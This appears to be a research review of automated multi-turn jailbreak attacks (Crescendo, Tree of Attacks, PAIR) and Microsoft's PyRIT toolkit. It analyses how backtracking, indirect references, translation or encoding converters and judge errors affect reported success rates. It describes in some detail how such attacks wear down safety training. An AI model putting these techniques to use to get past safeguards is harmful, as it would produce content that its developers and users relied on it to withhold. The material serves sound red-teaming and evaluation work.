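A tester who reaches the model through the usual kind of programming interface can easily delete a refused question, because the tester's program sends the whole conversation with each request and can leave the question out. Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_target.PromptChatTarget* describes a separate class for targets whose history the tester can set freely, even to turns that never took place. The class excludes realtime chat, where the tester does not send the history. PyRIT's version of Crescendo raises an error if the target is outside this class, according to Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.CrescendoAttack*.

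Ordinary users can sometimes backtrack too. In the manual tests, Russinovich and colleagues edited and resubmitted rejected questions in ChatGPT and Gemini, and started a new chat where a service had no editing feature. But a customer-service bot that stores the conversation on its own servers and doesn't let users edit it would keep every refusal, so a success rate measured with backtracking may overstate what a user of that bot could achieve.

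How much backtracking helps Crescendomation depends on the task. Russinovich and colleagues ran it on GPT-4 for 15 tasks with zero, five and ten backtracks. Without backtracking, the success rate stayed at 100% on one political misinformation task, but a hate-speech task proved difficult. Doubling the number of rounds to 20 only partly made up for the lack of backtracking.

PyRIT counts rounds differently from the published algorithm. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.multi_turn.crescendo* copies the target's conversation without its last turn, continues in the copy, and does not count this backtrack as a turn. The defaults are the same ten turns and ten backtracks, but they allow up to 20 messages in a run instead of ten. PyRIT also gives the attacker model less information after a refusal: the rejected question and a request to try another approach, but not the target's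 reason for declining. Two testers who both report "Crescendo, ten turns, ten backtracks" may therefore have run noticeably different tests.

### Evidence for the mechanism

Russinovich and colleagues suspected that related text accumulates in the conversation until it overrides the target's safety training. They tested this on Llama-2 70B, an open model whose word probabilities they could read. They used three messages to try to get a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The first asked for background on swearing in general, the second asked for background on that word, and the third asked for the paragraph, referring to the word only as "it". They then tried leaving messages out.

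| Already in the conversation | Next request | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Second message | 36.2% |
| First message and its answer | Second message | 99.99% |
| Second message and its answer | Third message | 17.3% |
| Both earlier messages and their answers | Third message | 99.9% |
| Both earlier messages and their answers | Third message, naming the word | under 1% |

Skipping the first message cut compliance with the final request from 99.9% to 17.3%, even though the target had already written about the word. Naming the word in the final request, instead of referring to the target's text, cut compliance to under 1%.

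The last result doesn't fit the researchers' hypothesis very well. The target had just as much related text in its history as in the row above, yet it would almost certainly have refused. So accumulated text was not enough, at least here, and the indirect wording of the request mattered a great deal.

The test also covers only one model from 2023, one conversation and one fairly mild objective. The percentages are probabilities that the reply would begin with "Sure", not shares of finished replies that complied. On this model, "Sure" usually led to compliance, while "I" usually led to a refusal. The results table has no control with an unrelated opening question, so it doesn't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of any friendly exchange beforehand.

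The researchers also gave Llama-2 its own answer to the second message one sentence at a time, and measured the probability of compliance with the third message after each addition. The probability rose as sentences accumulated, except when the added sentence was a reminder that the word was controversial. One sentence had a much larger effect than the others, but the probability still reached 100% when they removed it. They take this as evidence that the text as a whole is responsible, and it does count against a single sentence being the cause.

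Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, trained a small classifier to tell from the internal activations of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, whether the model was processing a harmful or a harmless reply. The classifier was trained only on single exchanges and was more than 99% accurate on examples it had not seen. They then applied it to the final, harmful replies of five successful Crescendo conversations, keeping the wording of each reply the same but varying how many of the preceding turns they gave the model. When they included more turns, the classifier labelled a smaller share of the reply as harmful, and the largest drop usually came with the first added turn.

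This fits the idea behind Crescendo, since the classifier rates the same text as less harmful after a gradual approach. But the lower rating may be partly due to the classifier's training, which included no long conversations, and that alone could have led it to misclassify one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested whether it matters who wrote the earlier text. They put the whole conversation up to the last question into a single user message, which removed the markers that identify some passages as the model's own. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the model generally still complied. The original explanation emphasized text that the model generated itself, but in this test of one small model and five conversations, the content of the text mattered and who wrote it made little difference. Using the target's own replies in Crescendo is still practical, because the single-message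 version requires the tester to supply them.

The same researchers used PyRIT to run Crescendo automatically against a version of Llama-3-8B with "circuit breakers", a form of training that disrupts the internal activations associated with harmful output. The automated judge scored 54.2% of the runs as successful, whereas earlier tests of circuit breakers with single-turn attacks had found an average success rate of 3.8%. The 54.2% figure is uncertain because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the automated judges did not always apply the same definition of a jailbreak as they did. For that reason, they carried out the five conversations by hand.

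### The comparison on 50 AdvBench tasks

Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendomation with four other methods on the same 50 AdvBench objectives that Mehrotra and colleagues had used for Tree of Attacks. The four were PAIR; the Contextual Interaction Attack, which asks a series of preparatory questions before the real one; Many-Shot Jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests; and Chain of Attack, which, like Crescendo, works over several turns. They scored all five methods with the same GPT-4 judging procedure. The targets were GPT-4 and Gemini Pro as they stood in 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

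| Method | GPT-4: average over runs | GPT-4: solved at least once | Gemini Pro: average over runs | Gemini Pro: solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-Shot Jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

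The averages are percentages of runs, and the other columns are percentages of tasks. With ten runs on each of 50 tasks, Crescendo's 56.2% average on GPT-4 means that 281 of 500 runs succeeded, compared with 200 for PAIR. Its 98% means that it succeeded at least once in ten runs on 49 of the 50 tasks, a generous measure that depends heavily on the number of runs.

In the abstract, Russinovich and colleagues put Crescendo's advantage at "29-61%" on GPT-4 and "49-71%" on Gemini Pro. Most readers would take these as percentage points or as the gain over the rival's score. They are neither. Each figure is the gap between Crescendo and a rival, divided by Crescendo's own score:

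(56.2 − 40.0) / 56.2 = 29% (PAIR on GPT-4)

(56.2 − 22.0) / 56.2 = 61% (Chain of Attack on GPT-4)

(82.6 − 42.4) / 82.6 = 49% (Contextual Interaction Attack on Gemini Pro)

(82.6 − 24.0) / 82.6 = 71% (Chain of Attack on Gemini Pro).

Crescendo's lead over PAIR on GPT-4 is 16.2 percentage points. Dividing that by PAIR's score of 40.0, the usual way to calculate an improvement, gives 40.5%. The advertised 29% falls between these two figures, so the unusual calculation does not simply exaggerate Crescendo's advantage, but it does mean that readers cannot interpret the claim without the table.

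The upper end of both ranges comes from Chain of Attack. Russinovich and colleagues used its default settings, which already include parallel runs, instead of running it ten times. It therefore has only one result per task, so its two columns are identical, and comparing its 22% with Crescendo's 98% compares one result with the best of ten. The averages are easier to compare, but the two methods still define a run differently. Without Chain of Attack, the advertised ranges shrink to 29–37% on GPT-4 and 49–60% on Gemini Pro.

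Two other methods compared with Crescendo may also have been at a disadvantage. No code for Many-Shot Jailbreaking was available, so Russinovich and colleagues wrote their own version. They had to take the harmful examples from another dataset and, on GPT-4, use 100 examples instead of the recommended 128. They used GPT-4 as PAIR's attacker model to make the comparison fair, but this may have weakened PAIR. Its average of 40% is well below the 60% that Mehrotra and colleagues had measured with Vicuna as the attacker, though differences in the judges and in the version of GPT-4 could also explain the gap.

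On GPT-4, most of Crescendo's lead over PAIR comes from tasks that PAIR never solved. PAIR solved 38 of the 50 tasks at least once, and it succeeded in about 53% of runs on those 38 (40.0% / 0.76). Crescendo solved 49 tasks and succeeded in about 57% of runs on them. But on Gemini Pro, Crescendo was also far more reliable on the tasks it solved, succeeding in 83% of runs, compared with 41% for PAIR on the tasks PAIR solved. These averages cover different sets of tasks, and Crescendo's include some that PAIR never solved.

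The table omits query counts and doesn't include Tree of Attacks. That method's 90% success rate on GPT-4 came from one search per objective and a different judging procedure, so the table is not evidence that Crescendo was stronger.

### Other tasks and models

On 100 tasks drawn at random from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4 in 63.2% of runs and Many-Shot Jailbreaking in 38.9%. At least one run succeeded on 91% of tasks for Crescendo and 70% for Many-Shot Jailbreaking. The researchers then completed Crescendo's nine remaining tasks by hand, so those failures reflected the limits of the automated attacker. *X-Teaming* (2025), which introduces a newer multi-turn method, lists Crescendo at 46% under HarmBench evaluation, not far above PAIR's 39% and well below the 83–85% it gives for three later multi-turn methods. The gap between 46% and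 91% illustrates how much Crescendo's success rate on HarmBench depends on the target, the judge and the number of runs.

The conversations are usually short. For each of 15 tasks on five models, Russinovich and colleagues list the fewest turns Crescendomation needed to succeed across ten runs. It needed five turns or fewer in 67 of the 75 combinations and never succeeded in three. In 13 combinations, mostly involving misinformation, it succeeded in one turn, so those successes can't have depended on gradual escalation. A typical successful run would take longer than these minimums.

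The researchers also replayed the questions from successful conversations on other models, without adapting them. The replayed questions worked at least 90% of the time on one misinformation task, on both GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, but hardly ever on two of the harder tasks. Fresh runs against the target did better overall. Some of the replayed questions referred to answers that the new target had never given. Any stored dialogue has this weakness, but it is probably worse for Crescendo, which relies on the target's exact words.

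Two defences that add a reminder of the model's values to every user message reduced Crescendomation's success rate against GPT-4 on some of the more difficult tasks, but made little difference on several others. Allowing Crescendomation more turns or more backtracks reversed part of the reduction.

Testers still use the method on newer models. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, used PyRIT to generate 7,525 Crescendo conversations with four open models, allowing eight turns and two backtracks in each. An automated judge counted 69.6% of them as successful, and the successful ones lasted 3.3 turns on average. 2,926 conversations reached a sixth turn and 21.9% of those succeeded, so nearly nine in ten successes came within the first five turns. But the attack stops as soon as the judge reports a success, so a judge that reports success too readily would also produce short conversations.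 The judge was gpt-oss-120b, which was also one of the four targets.

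## What the judge does inside the search

In Tree of Attacks and Crescendo, the judge's verdicts help determine what the attacker model writes next and when the search ends. A tester who changes the judge therefore gets different replies from the target model, as well as different scores.

The judge has several jobs, and a mistake causes different problems in each. In the table below, a lenient error favours the attack, such as a false positive, and a strict error counts against it, such as a false negative.

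| Job | Lenient error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the search (both methods) | The search ends on a failed attempt and reports a success | The search continues past a real success |
| Ranking branches (TAP) | A poor prompt takes the place of a better one | TAP deletes a promising prompt |
| Supplying the score that the attacker model reads (both methods) | The attacker model builds on an approach that isn't working | The attacker model gives up an approach that is working |
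| Checking the topic (TAP) | An off-topic prompt uses up a query and enters the history | TAP deletes a good prompt before the target sees it |
| Detecting refusals, which triggers backtracking (Crescendo) | A refusal stays in the target's history | Crescendo deletes a useful answer and loses a round |

A lenient error in the first job is the hardest to undo, because one mistaken 10 can end a TAP search that had 300 queries left. A strict error is often recoverable. If a reply that deserved a 10 gets an 8, its prompt will usually stay in the tree, and one of the variants may get a 10 in the next round. Crescendo can likewise continue from a reply that its Judge scored too low.

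Strict errors by Crescendo's Refusal Judge are harder to recover from because, in the published algorithm, the other judges never see a reply it has classed as a refusal. Some successful attacks look like refusals at first. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models and read a sample of jailbreaks that a panel of judge models had confirmed. Roughly a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, then supplied the harmful content. These replies came from a single-prompt attack, so the share may differ in Crescendo. But a Refusal Judge that relied on the opening words would delete such replies, and Crescendomation would record each success as a refusal.

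Errors in the score are less visible because they change the course of the search without ending it. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents another multi-turn attack, notes that one wrong verdict mid-conversation can redirect the later turns, so the same attacker model may produce different conversations under a noisier judge. The problem can grow when developers train the attacker model on the judge's verdicts. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) warns that repeated training may amplify a bias towards false positives until the attacker model exploits the judge's mistakes instead of finding harmful replies. TAP and Crescendo don't retrain the attacker model, but the model reads the scores and builds on whatever raised them, so a milder form of this exploitation probably occurs within a single search.

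### Replacing TAP's judge

Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP with three substitutes for GPT-4 as the judge. The first was GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same instructions. The second was Llama Guard, which received the target's reply with an empty prompt in place of the real one and reported a jailbreak if it classed the reply as unsafe. The third was a search for refusal phrases. GPT-4 still decided which final results counted as successes, so the success rates below all use the same standard. The query counts are averages per objective.

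| Judge inside the search | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98%, 11.8 queries | 76%, 23.1 queries | 84%, 22.5 queries |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 14%, 4.7 queries | 4%, 4.9 queries | 4%, 4.4 queries |
| Refusal phrases, no topic check | 24%, 5.2 queries | 8%, 5.0 queries | 4%, 5.6 queries |
| Llama Guard, no topic check | 62%, 47.4 queries | 27%, 72.2 queries | 26%, 78.7 queries |

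(The 27% can't be exact for 50 objectives, and the paper's text gives 68% instead of 62% for Llama Guard on Vicuna.)

TAP's success rate on GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 4% when GPT-3.5 was the judge, although the attacker model was the same. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5 reported jailbreaks that had not happened, which stopped the search too early. The average of 4.4 queries per search supports this explanation, since TAP can send four prompts in its first round alone. But GPT-3.5 also did the topic check, and it could have ended some searches without any reported success by wrongly deleting every variant.

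The phrase search is a clearer case because it had no topic check. Without one, a failed attack search should send 340 messages, but all 50 attack searches on GPT-4-Turbo together sent only about 280. Nearly all of them must therefore have ended in a reported jailbreak, yet GPT-4 judged only two to be jailbreaks. A tester who trusted the phrase search would have reported a success rate close to 100%. The phrase search probably counted harmless answers to off-topic prompts as jailbreaks because they contained no refusal phrases.

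Llama Guard's results are harder to interpret. It was not given the objective, so an unsafe reply on another subject could end the search, while a real success that it classed as safe would let the search continue. The high query counts suggest that it stopped searches much less readily than the other two substitutes, but the success rates don't distinguish between the two kinds of error. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found more generally that such a classifier is a poor judge of whether a reply completes the requested task, and that using one had inflated apparent success on some attacks by 41–68%.

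The missing topic check also accounts for part of the drop. TAP without that check achieved 72% on GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-4 as the judge, which is a fairer baseline than 84% for Llama Guard's 26%. Mehrotra and colleagues call Llama Guard promising and suggest that several small models, each specialised in one kind of harm, might match GPT-4 as a judge, but a 46-point gap is weak support for that. Even PAIR, the simpler method, reached 44% on the same target with GPT-4 as its judge, so the choice of judge mattered at least as much here as the search method.

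These results also help to separate the judge's role in ranking prompts from its role in stopping the search. When GPT-4 gave only a pass or a fail, TAP could no longer rank failed prompts but still had a good rule for stopping, and it did no worse. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, TAP still had a ten-point scale but stopped on false successes. In this test, at least, TAP depended far more on stopping at the right time than on ranking prompts finely.

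### Human labels for the same results

GPT-4 made the final count in the replacement test, but it can also be wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore labelled the results of their main comparison between TAP and PAIR by hand, following guidelines from earlier research. The leads below are in percentage points.

| Target | TAP: GPT-4's count | TAP: human count | PAIR: GPT-4's count | PAIR: human count | TAP's lead: GPT-4's count | TAP's lead: human count |
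|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 84% | 94% | 82% | 4 | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76% | 80% | 56% | 68% | 20 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 74% | 60% | 60% | 30 | 14 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 76% | 44% | 58% | 40 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% | 78% | 62% | 16 | 26 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 70% | 86% | 62% | 12 | 8 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 76% | 81% | 62% | 15 | 14 |
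| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 42% | 24% | 22% | 36 | 20 |

TAP stays ahead of PAIR on every target when humans label the results instead of GPT-4, but its lead shrinks on seven of the nine. On GPT-4-Turbo it falls from 40 points to 18, because the humans accepted fewer of TAP's results than GPT-4 did and more of PAIR's. On GPT-4o it grows from 16 points to 26. The researchers labelled the results for GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus later than the others, so their standard may have shifted. That wouldn't explain the larger lead on GPT-4o, since they labelled both methods' results together without knowing which method produced each one.

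The published error rates don't fit this table well. Mehrotra and colleagues report that GPT-4 had a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 0%. With no false negatives, GPT-4's count of successes should be at least as high as the human count. It is lower for TAP on GPT-3.5 (76% against 80%), PAIR on GPT-3.5 (56% against 68%) and PAIR on GPT-4-Turbo (44% against 58%), which implies that GPT-4 missed at least two, six and seven successes out of 50, respectively.

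GPT-4 was supposed to give a 10 only to a full and detailed answer, but the human labellers may have accepted less complete ones. If so, the 15 results come partly from a disagreement about how complete an answer must be to count. The 0% figure still can't describe how GPT-4's verdicts compare with the human labels in this table.

### Judges that won't declare a success

A judge with safety training may be reluctant to approve harmful text even when its only task is to decide whether the text meets an objective. Russinovich and colleagues attribute GPT-4's contradictory verdicts in Crescendo to this reluctance, since it called a completed task unsuccessful because the reply broke safety rules. In the museum example, the judge would acknowledge that the target had written a proper limerick about a teapot but mark the attempt as failed because the museum forbids verse. Mehrotra and colleagues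 mention a related risk, that the judge may refuse to assess harmful material at all.

Judges can miss many successful jailbreaks. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested three chat models as judges and found that they recognised between 6% and 65% of the real successes, although most of the successes they reported were genuine.

Crescendo's Secondary Judge can catch such contradictory verdicts because the contradiction shows in the first Judge's explanation. But it can also overturn a correct verdict. Suppose the target only described how limericks are built, and the first Judge correctly reported a failure and added that the target had followed the museum's rules. The Secondary Judge might treat that remark as a sign of excessive caution and change the verdict to a success. It could also change a real success to a failure because the explanation was muddled.

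Russinovich and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of new error but say they are much rarer than the errors the Secondary Judge corrects. Both judges are GPT-4, so they may make some of the same mistakes, and both will probably miss a flaw that doesn't show in the explanation. The researchers also reviewed the highest-scoring results by hand. This can remove false positives, but it is unlikely to find a success that the judges scored low.

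The Crescendo paper used two commercial content filters as a further check, Google's Perspective API and Microsoft's Azure Content Filter. These rate text for qualities such as toxicity or violence, not for whether it meets the objective, and they don't cover misinformation, the subject of several Crescendo tasks.

### How false successes accumulate

A search gives the judge many opportunities to make a false positive error, and one is enough to produce a false success. Let f be the probability that the judge accepts a failed reply. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in n failed replies is

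F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With a 1% false positive rate and 30 judgements, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. At a 2% rate, it is 45%. The table applies this formula to the largest number of replies each method can send to the judge at its usual settings.

| Failed replies judged | Corresponding search | F at a 1% false positive rate | F at a 2% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
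| 10 | One Crescendo run | 10% | 18% |
| 30 | None (the example above) | 26% | 45% |
| 60 | PAIR with 20 streams | 45% | 70% |
| 100 | Ten Crescendo runs | 63% | 87% |
| 340 | TAP at full size | 97% | 99.9% |

The risk is therefore greater for Crescendo's "solved at least once in ten runs" figure than for its average over runs. It is also greater for resistant targets, because the judge has to score a long series of failed attempts, whereas a weak target usually yields a real success after only a few decisions.

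Simple pattern-matching judges can produce a false success almost immediately. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It puts the false positive rate of typical pattern-matching judges at roughly 30%. At that rate, if TAP collected four failed replies in its first round, the most it can, the judge would mark at least one as a success 76% of the time.

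*Agentic Security* measures how strongly a positive verdict indicates success by its likelihood ratio, the judge's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. A judge that accepts 90% of real successes and 1% of failures has a ratio of 90 for a single reply. Over 30 failed replies, the chance that it accepts at least one is 26%, so the ratio for the whole search is at most 1 / 0.26, or about 4. A judge that is very accurate on single replies can therefore give fairly weak evidence that a search has succeeded.

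Mehrotra and colleagues' results for PaLM-2 show this on real data. GPT-4 accepted TAP's result on 49 of 50 objectives, and the human labellers accepted 35, so at least 14 of the 49 were false successes by the human standard. TAP sent PaLM-2 an average of 16.2 queries per objective, or about 810 in all. Those 14 errors are less than 2% of GPT-4's verdicts, but they made more than a quarter of the reported jailbreaks false.

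The same judge did far better on Llama-2-7B, where it reported only two jailbreaks in about 3,300 replies, so its false positive rate was below 0.1%. Llama-2 probably gave mostly plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, while PaLM-2 may have given more partial or evasive answers. A single false positive rate for a judge can therefore be misleading, even if the attacker model and objectives stay the same.

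This variation also means that errors are unlikely to be independent. *ATTCK-R* models them as independent but notes that a judge that misreads one conversation may misread others like it. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of failed replies on one objective in 20, and none on the others. Its overall false positive rate is still 1%. After 30 failures on every objective, it will almost certainly have reported a false success on about 5% of objectives, whereas independent errors at the same overall rate would affect about 26%.

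Correlation of this kind makes the total smaller, but the judge will probably make the same mistake on the same objective if the tester repeats the search, so averaging over several runs will not remove it. The error rate f may also rise as the search continues, because an attacker model that receives high scores for confusing replies will adjust its prompts to elicit more of them.

Programmers face a similar problem when they let a model write many versions of a program and keep one that passes their tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that the share of faulty programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts. The model solved the easy tasks quickly, and false positives were more common on the hard tasks that remained. Jailbreak searches probably follow the same pattern, since the easy objectives drop out first.

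False negatives matter less when the search produces several successes, provided the judge's errors are independent. If a judge misses half of all real successes and the search produces three, the chance that it misses all three is 12.5%. But if the judge consistently rejects one kind of content, it will miss every success of that kind, however many the search produces.

### Scoring the final result again

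A tester can reduce false successes by giving the final transcripts to a different judge. This helps most when the two judges make different mistakes. Franco used one model to guide and stop each search, then asked five judges from different companies to examine every reported success. The table shows the share of reported successes that at least four of the five judges confirmed, for TAP and PAIR against two Anthropic models released in 2026.

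| Target | TAP: successes confirmed | PAIR: successes confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.9% | 29.6% |

Without the panel, PAIR's success rate on Opus 4.8 would have been more than six times as high. PAIR could send up to 96 prompts per objective in this study, while TAP's settings allowed at most 24. PAIR's confirmation rates were lower, as expected if false positives accumulate over more prompts, though other differences between the methods may contribute.

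PAIR was set to stop as soon as the first judge reported a success, so a mistaken report could end a search early. The panel confirmed 333 PAIR jailbreaks on Opus 4.8, which implies that the first judge had reported about 2,150 and the panel had rejected about 1,800. If each report ended one search, about 1,800 of the 4,346 searches stopped on a reply that the panel didn't accept. Some of those searches might have found a real jailbreak with their remaining queries, but the panel could only review replies the target had already given.

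The measured rates also leave out successes that the first judge missed, because the panel reviewed only the ones that judge reported. Franco therefore describes the rates as lower bounds. This holds only if the panel is right, since false positives shared by four of the five judges would still raise the rates.

A high confirmation rate doesn't prove that the judge inside the search is good. On a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, the panel confirmed 93.8% of TAP's reported successes. In that round, the attacker model also served as the judge inside the search. This judge may have been more accurate than the one in the earlier rounds, or only stricter. If it was only stricter, it could have missed many successes, which the panel would then never have reviewed.

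Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report in *REPRO* that a newer search method had a 100% success rate on all 36 models tested. They note that the same judge scored the candidates, stopped the search and counted the final successes. A second judge could show that some of those successes were false, but not whether further searching would have found real ones instead.

It would be better to get the second opinion before the search stops, so that the search could continue if another judge rejected a reported success. This would take little extra compute as long as such reports were rare. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that TAP could use the rule from their transfer test inside the search, accepting a reply if any of ten verdicts was positive. If errors were independent, this would raise a 1% false positive rate to almost 10% per reply, whereas requiring two positive verdicts out of three would lower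 it to about 0.03%.

These figures exaggerate the effect of running one model repeatedly, because it often repeats the same error on the same reply. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies how to divide computation between generating and checking answers, models the correlation between repeated checks and estimates it from a pilot run. A red-teamer could do the same by running the judge several times on each of a small set of failed replies before deciding how many verdicts to require.

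## PyRIT, 2024 to 2026

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, lets a tester run Crescendo, Tree of Attacks and other attacks without writing the search code. The tester still chooses the attacker model, the judge and the limits of the search, so two people running the same named attack can carry out quite different tests.

### From scripts to a toolkit

Microsoft released PyRIT as open-source software on 22 February 2024. Its AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI systems before release, had started with one-off scripts in 2022 and added features as it needed them. Microsoft had designed its earlier automation tool, Counterfit (2021), for older kinds of machine learning. In one test of a Copilot product, the team generated several thousand malicious prompts and used PyRIT to score the replies in hours instead of weeks. In the announcement, Microsoft recommended PyRIT for finding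 weak spots that a person can then explore, and said that it does not replace manual testing.

The release came about six weeks before the Crescendo paper. The first version already had a simpler multi-turn loop, in which PyRIT sent a message, scored the reply and used the score to write the next message. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues described the toolkit in more detail in *PyRIT* (October 2024) and reported that the AI Red Team had used it in over 100 operations.

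The paper calls the component that runs an attack an "orchestrator". Microsoft now calls it an "attack", so CrescendoOrchestrator has become CrescendoAttack. Third parties still use the earlier name, including the software review site AppSec Santa, which lists version 0.11.0, from February 2026, as the latest release. Microsoft has kept updating the documentation since then, and one tutorial includes results from June 2026.

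The project's home page, Microsoft's *PyRIT*, describes two larger additions. The scenario framework runs prepared combinations of attacks and datasets over hundreds of objectives, on subjects such as data leakage and psychosocial risks. CoPyRIT is a graphical interface for people who want to write the messages themselves and share findings with a team. Microsoft also offers a hosted AI Red Teaming Agent built on PyRIT. Its success rates depend on the choice of attack, judge and threshold, as the toolkit's do, even if the customer doesn't make those choices.

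### One objective, six components

Suppose a zoo has named a penguin chick Pebble and told its visitor chatbot to keep the name secret until a ceremony. A tester wants to find out whether the chatbot will reveal it.

| Component | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Holds the objectives and any prepared prompts | "Get the chatbot to give the chick's name" |
| Attack strategy | Decides what to send next and when to stop | Crescendo, which opens by asking how zoos choose names |
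| Converter | Changes a message on its way to the target | Translates the question into French |
| Target | Connects PyRIT to the system under test | The chatbot's programming interface |
| Scorer | Judges the reply | Looks for the word "Pebble" |
| Memory | Stores messages, scores and results | Keeps the English question, the French version, the reply and the verdict |

A tester can write the dataset or use an existing one. Ozmen and Majumdar took their objectives from three collections that come with PyRIT, including AdvBench and HarmBench.

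Converters were not among the five components in the February 2024 announcement. In Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, an August 2025 interview, Roman Lutz and Tori Westerhoff of the AI Red Team discussed how translating a prompt or encoding it as a string of letters and digits often gets it past a filter designed for plain English. Memory keeps both the original and converted prompts, so a person can read the log later without decoding it. A converter can also garble a prompt, for example by translating it badly, and a nonsensical answer to that prompt is not evidence of good safety training.

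Lutz recommended testing a product through the interface that customers use. A test that goes straight to the model may reach the wrong version or miss faults in the surrounding software. PyRIT can operate a web page through an automated browser, but Crescendo needs a target whose conversation history it can edit, and few public web pages allow that. In the zoo example, a tester would probably have to choose between testing the page that visitors see and using Crescendo with backtracking.

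An attack strategy in PyRIT need not be adaptive. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* lists six strategies, one of which sends a fixed series of prompts in a single conversation. Another, Chunked Request, asks for a secret one piece at a time. By default, each request covers 50 characters of an expected 200, so the attack sends four messages however the target responds. A report that a tester "used PyRIT" therefore doesn't show whether the test was static or adaptive.

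Microsoft recommends an attacker model without content moderation for the adaptive strategies, because a model with ordinary safeguards may refuse to write the messages. Testers therefore need access to such a model, and the strength of their attacks depends on which models they can use.

### From a grade to a success

PyRIT's simplest scorers search for patterns in the text, such as the typical format of a leaked password or access key. In the zoo example, a search for "Pebble" takes very little computation and is correct as long as the chatbot spells the name normally, but it would miss a reply that gave the name backwards.

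Other scorers use a language model to answer a true-or-false question about the reply or to grade it. PyRIT can also use Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service that rates text for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. That service wouldn't help here, because a penguin's name doesn't fall into any of those categories. A person can also give the final score, which Lutz and Westerhoff recommend for new or ambiguous kinds of harm.

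Microsoft converts every grade to a number between 0 and 1:

score = (grade − lowest grade) / (highest grade − lowest grade).

On a five-point scale, a 3 becomes 0.5 and a 4 becomes 0.75. A threshold scorer then returns "true" if the score reaches the threshold. In a multi-turn attack, a "true" result ends the run.

Suppose the chatbot says that the chick's name rhymes with "treble", and the judge gives this hint 4 out of 5. Microsoft's documentation for the old CrescendoOrchestrator listed a default threshold of 0.7, so the attack would stop and report a success. The newer CrescendoAttack appears to use 0.8, since that figure is in the output of a tutorial that doesn't set a threshold. With that threshold the attack would continue, and might get the actual name on the next turn or never.

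The effect of a threshold depends on the scale. With five grades, only a 5 can reach a threshold above 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore excludes replies graded 4, but raising it further to 0.9 changes nothing. On the ten-point scale from the Tree of Attacks paper, a 9 becomes (9 − 1) / 9, or 0.89, which would pass a threshold of 0.8 although the paper accepts only a 10.

Some replies contain nothing to score, because a filter blocked them or an error occurred. By default, PyRIT gives these replies a score of 0 or "false". This makes sense for a blocked reply, but it also makes an error look as if the target resisted the attack. The explanation stored with the score distinguishes the two cases, so a tester who sees an unusually low success rate can check it for errors.

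### Microsoft's tests of its own scorers

In *Scoring Scorers*, a post on PyRIT's blog, Justin Song (2026) explains why Microsoft began checking the project's scorers against human judgments. The first scorers looked for fixed strings, such as "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. The team then switched to language models as judges and noticed that they sometimes counted replies that were off topic or only sounded dangerous as successful attacks, and missed harmful content wrapped in polite disclaimers. Because these observations were anecdotal, the AI Red Team and outside experts spent months collecting and grading several hundred prompt–reply pairs, which are now public in PyRIT's code repository.

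For true-or-false scorers, the reference label is the majority vote of the human graders, according to Microsoft's *pyrit.score.ObjectiveScorerMetrics*. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* reports results for the best five of ten configurations, ranked by F1, which is 2PR / (P + R) for precision P and recall R. The table below keeps that order. The documentation does not include the two columns of counts, but the published percentages all fit a set of 395 replies, with 191 labelled by the graders as successes and 204 as failures.

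| Scorer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Real successes missed (of 191) | Failures passed (of 204) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal check, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 75.9% | 95.8% | 8 | 58 |
| Refusal check, "gpt-4o-unsafe" | 79.2% | 70.4% | 98.4% | 3 | 79 |
| Refusal check, "gpt-4o-unsafe", temperature 0.9 | 77.7% | 69.0% | 97.9% | 4 | 84 |
| True-or-false question, GPT-4o, temperature 0.9 | 81.3% | 88.7% | 70.2% | 57 | 17 |
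| True-or-false question, GPT-4o, temperature 0.9 | 74.2% | 86.8% | 55.0% | 86 | 16 |

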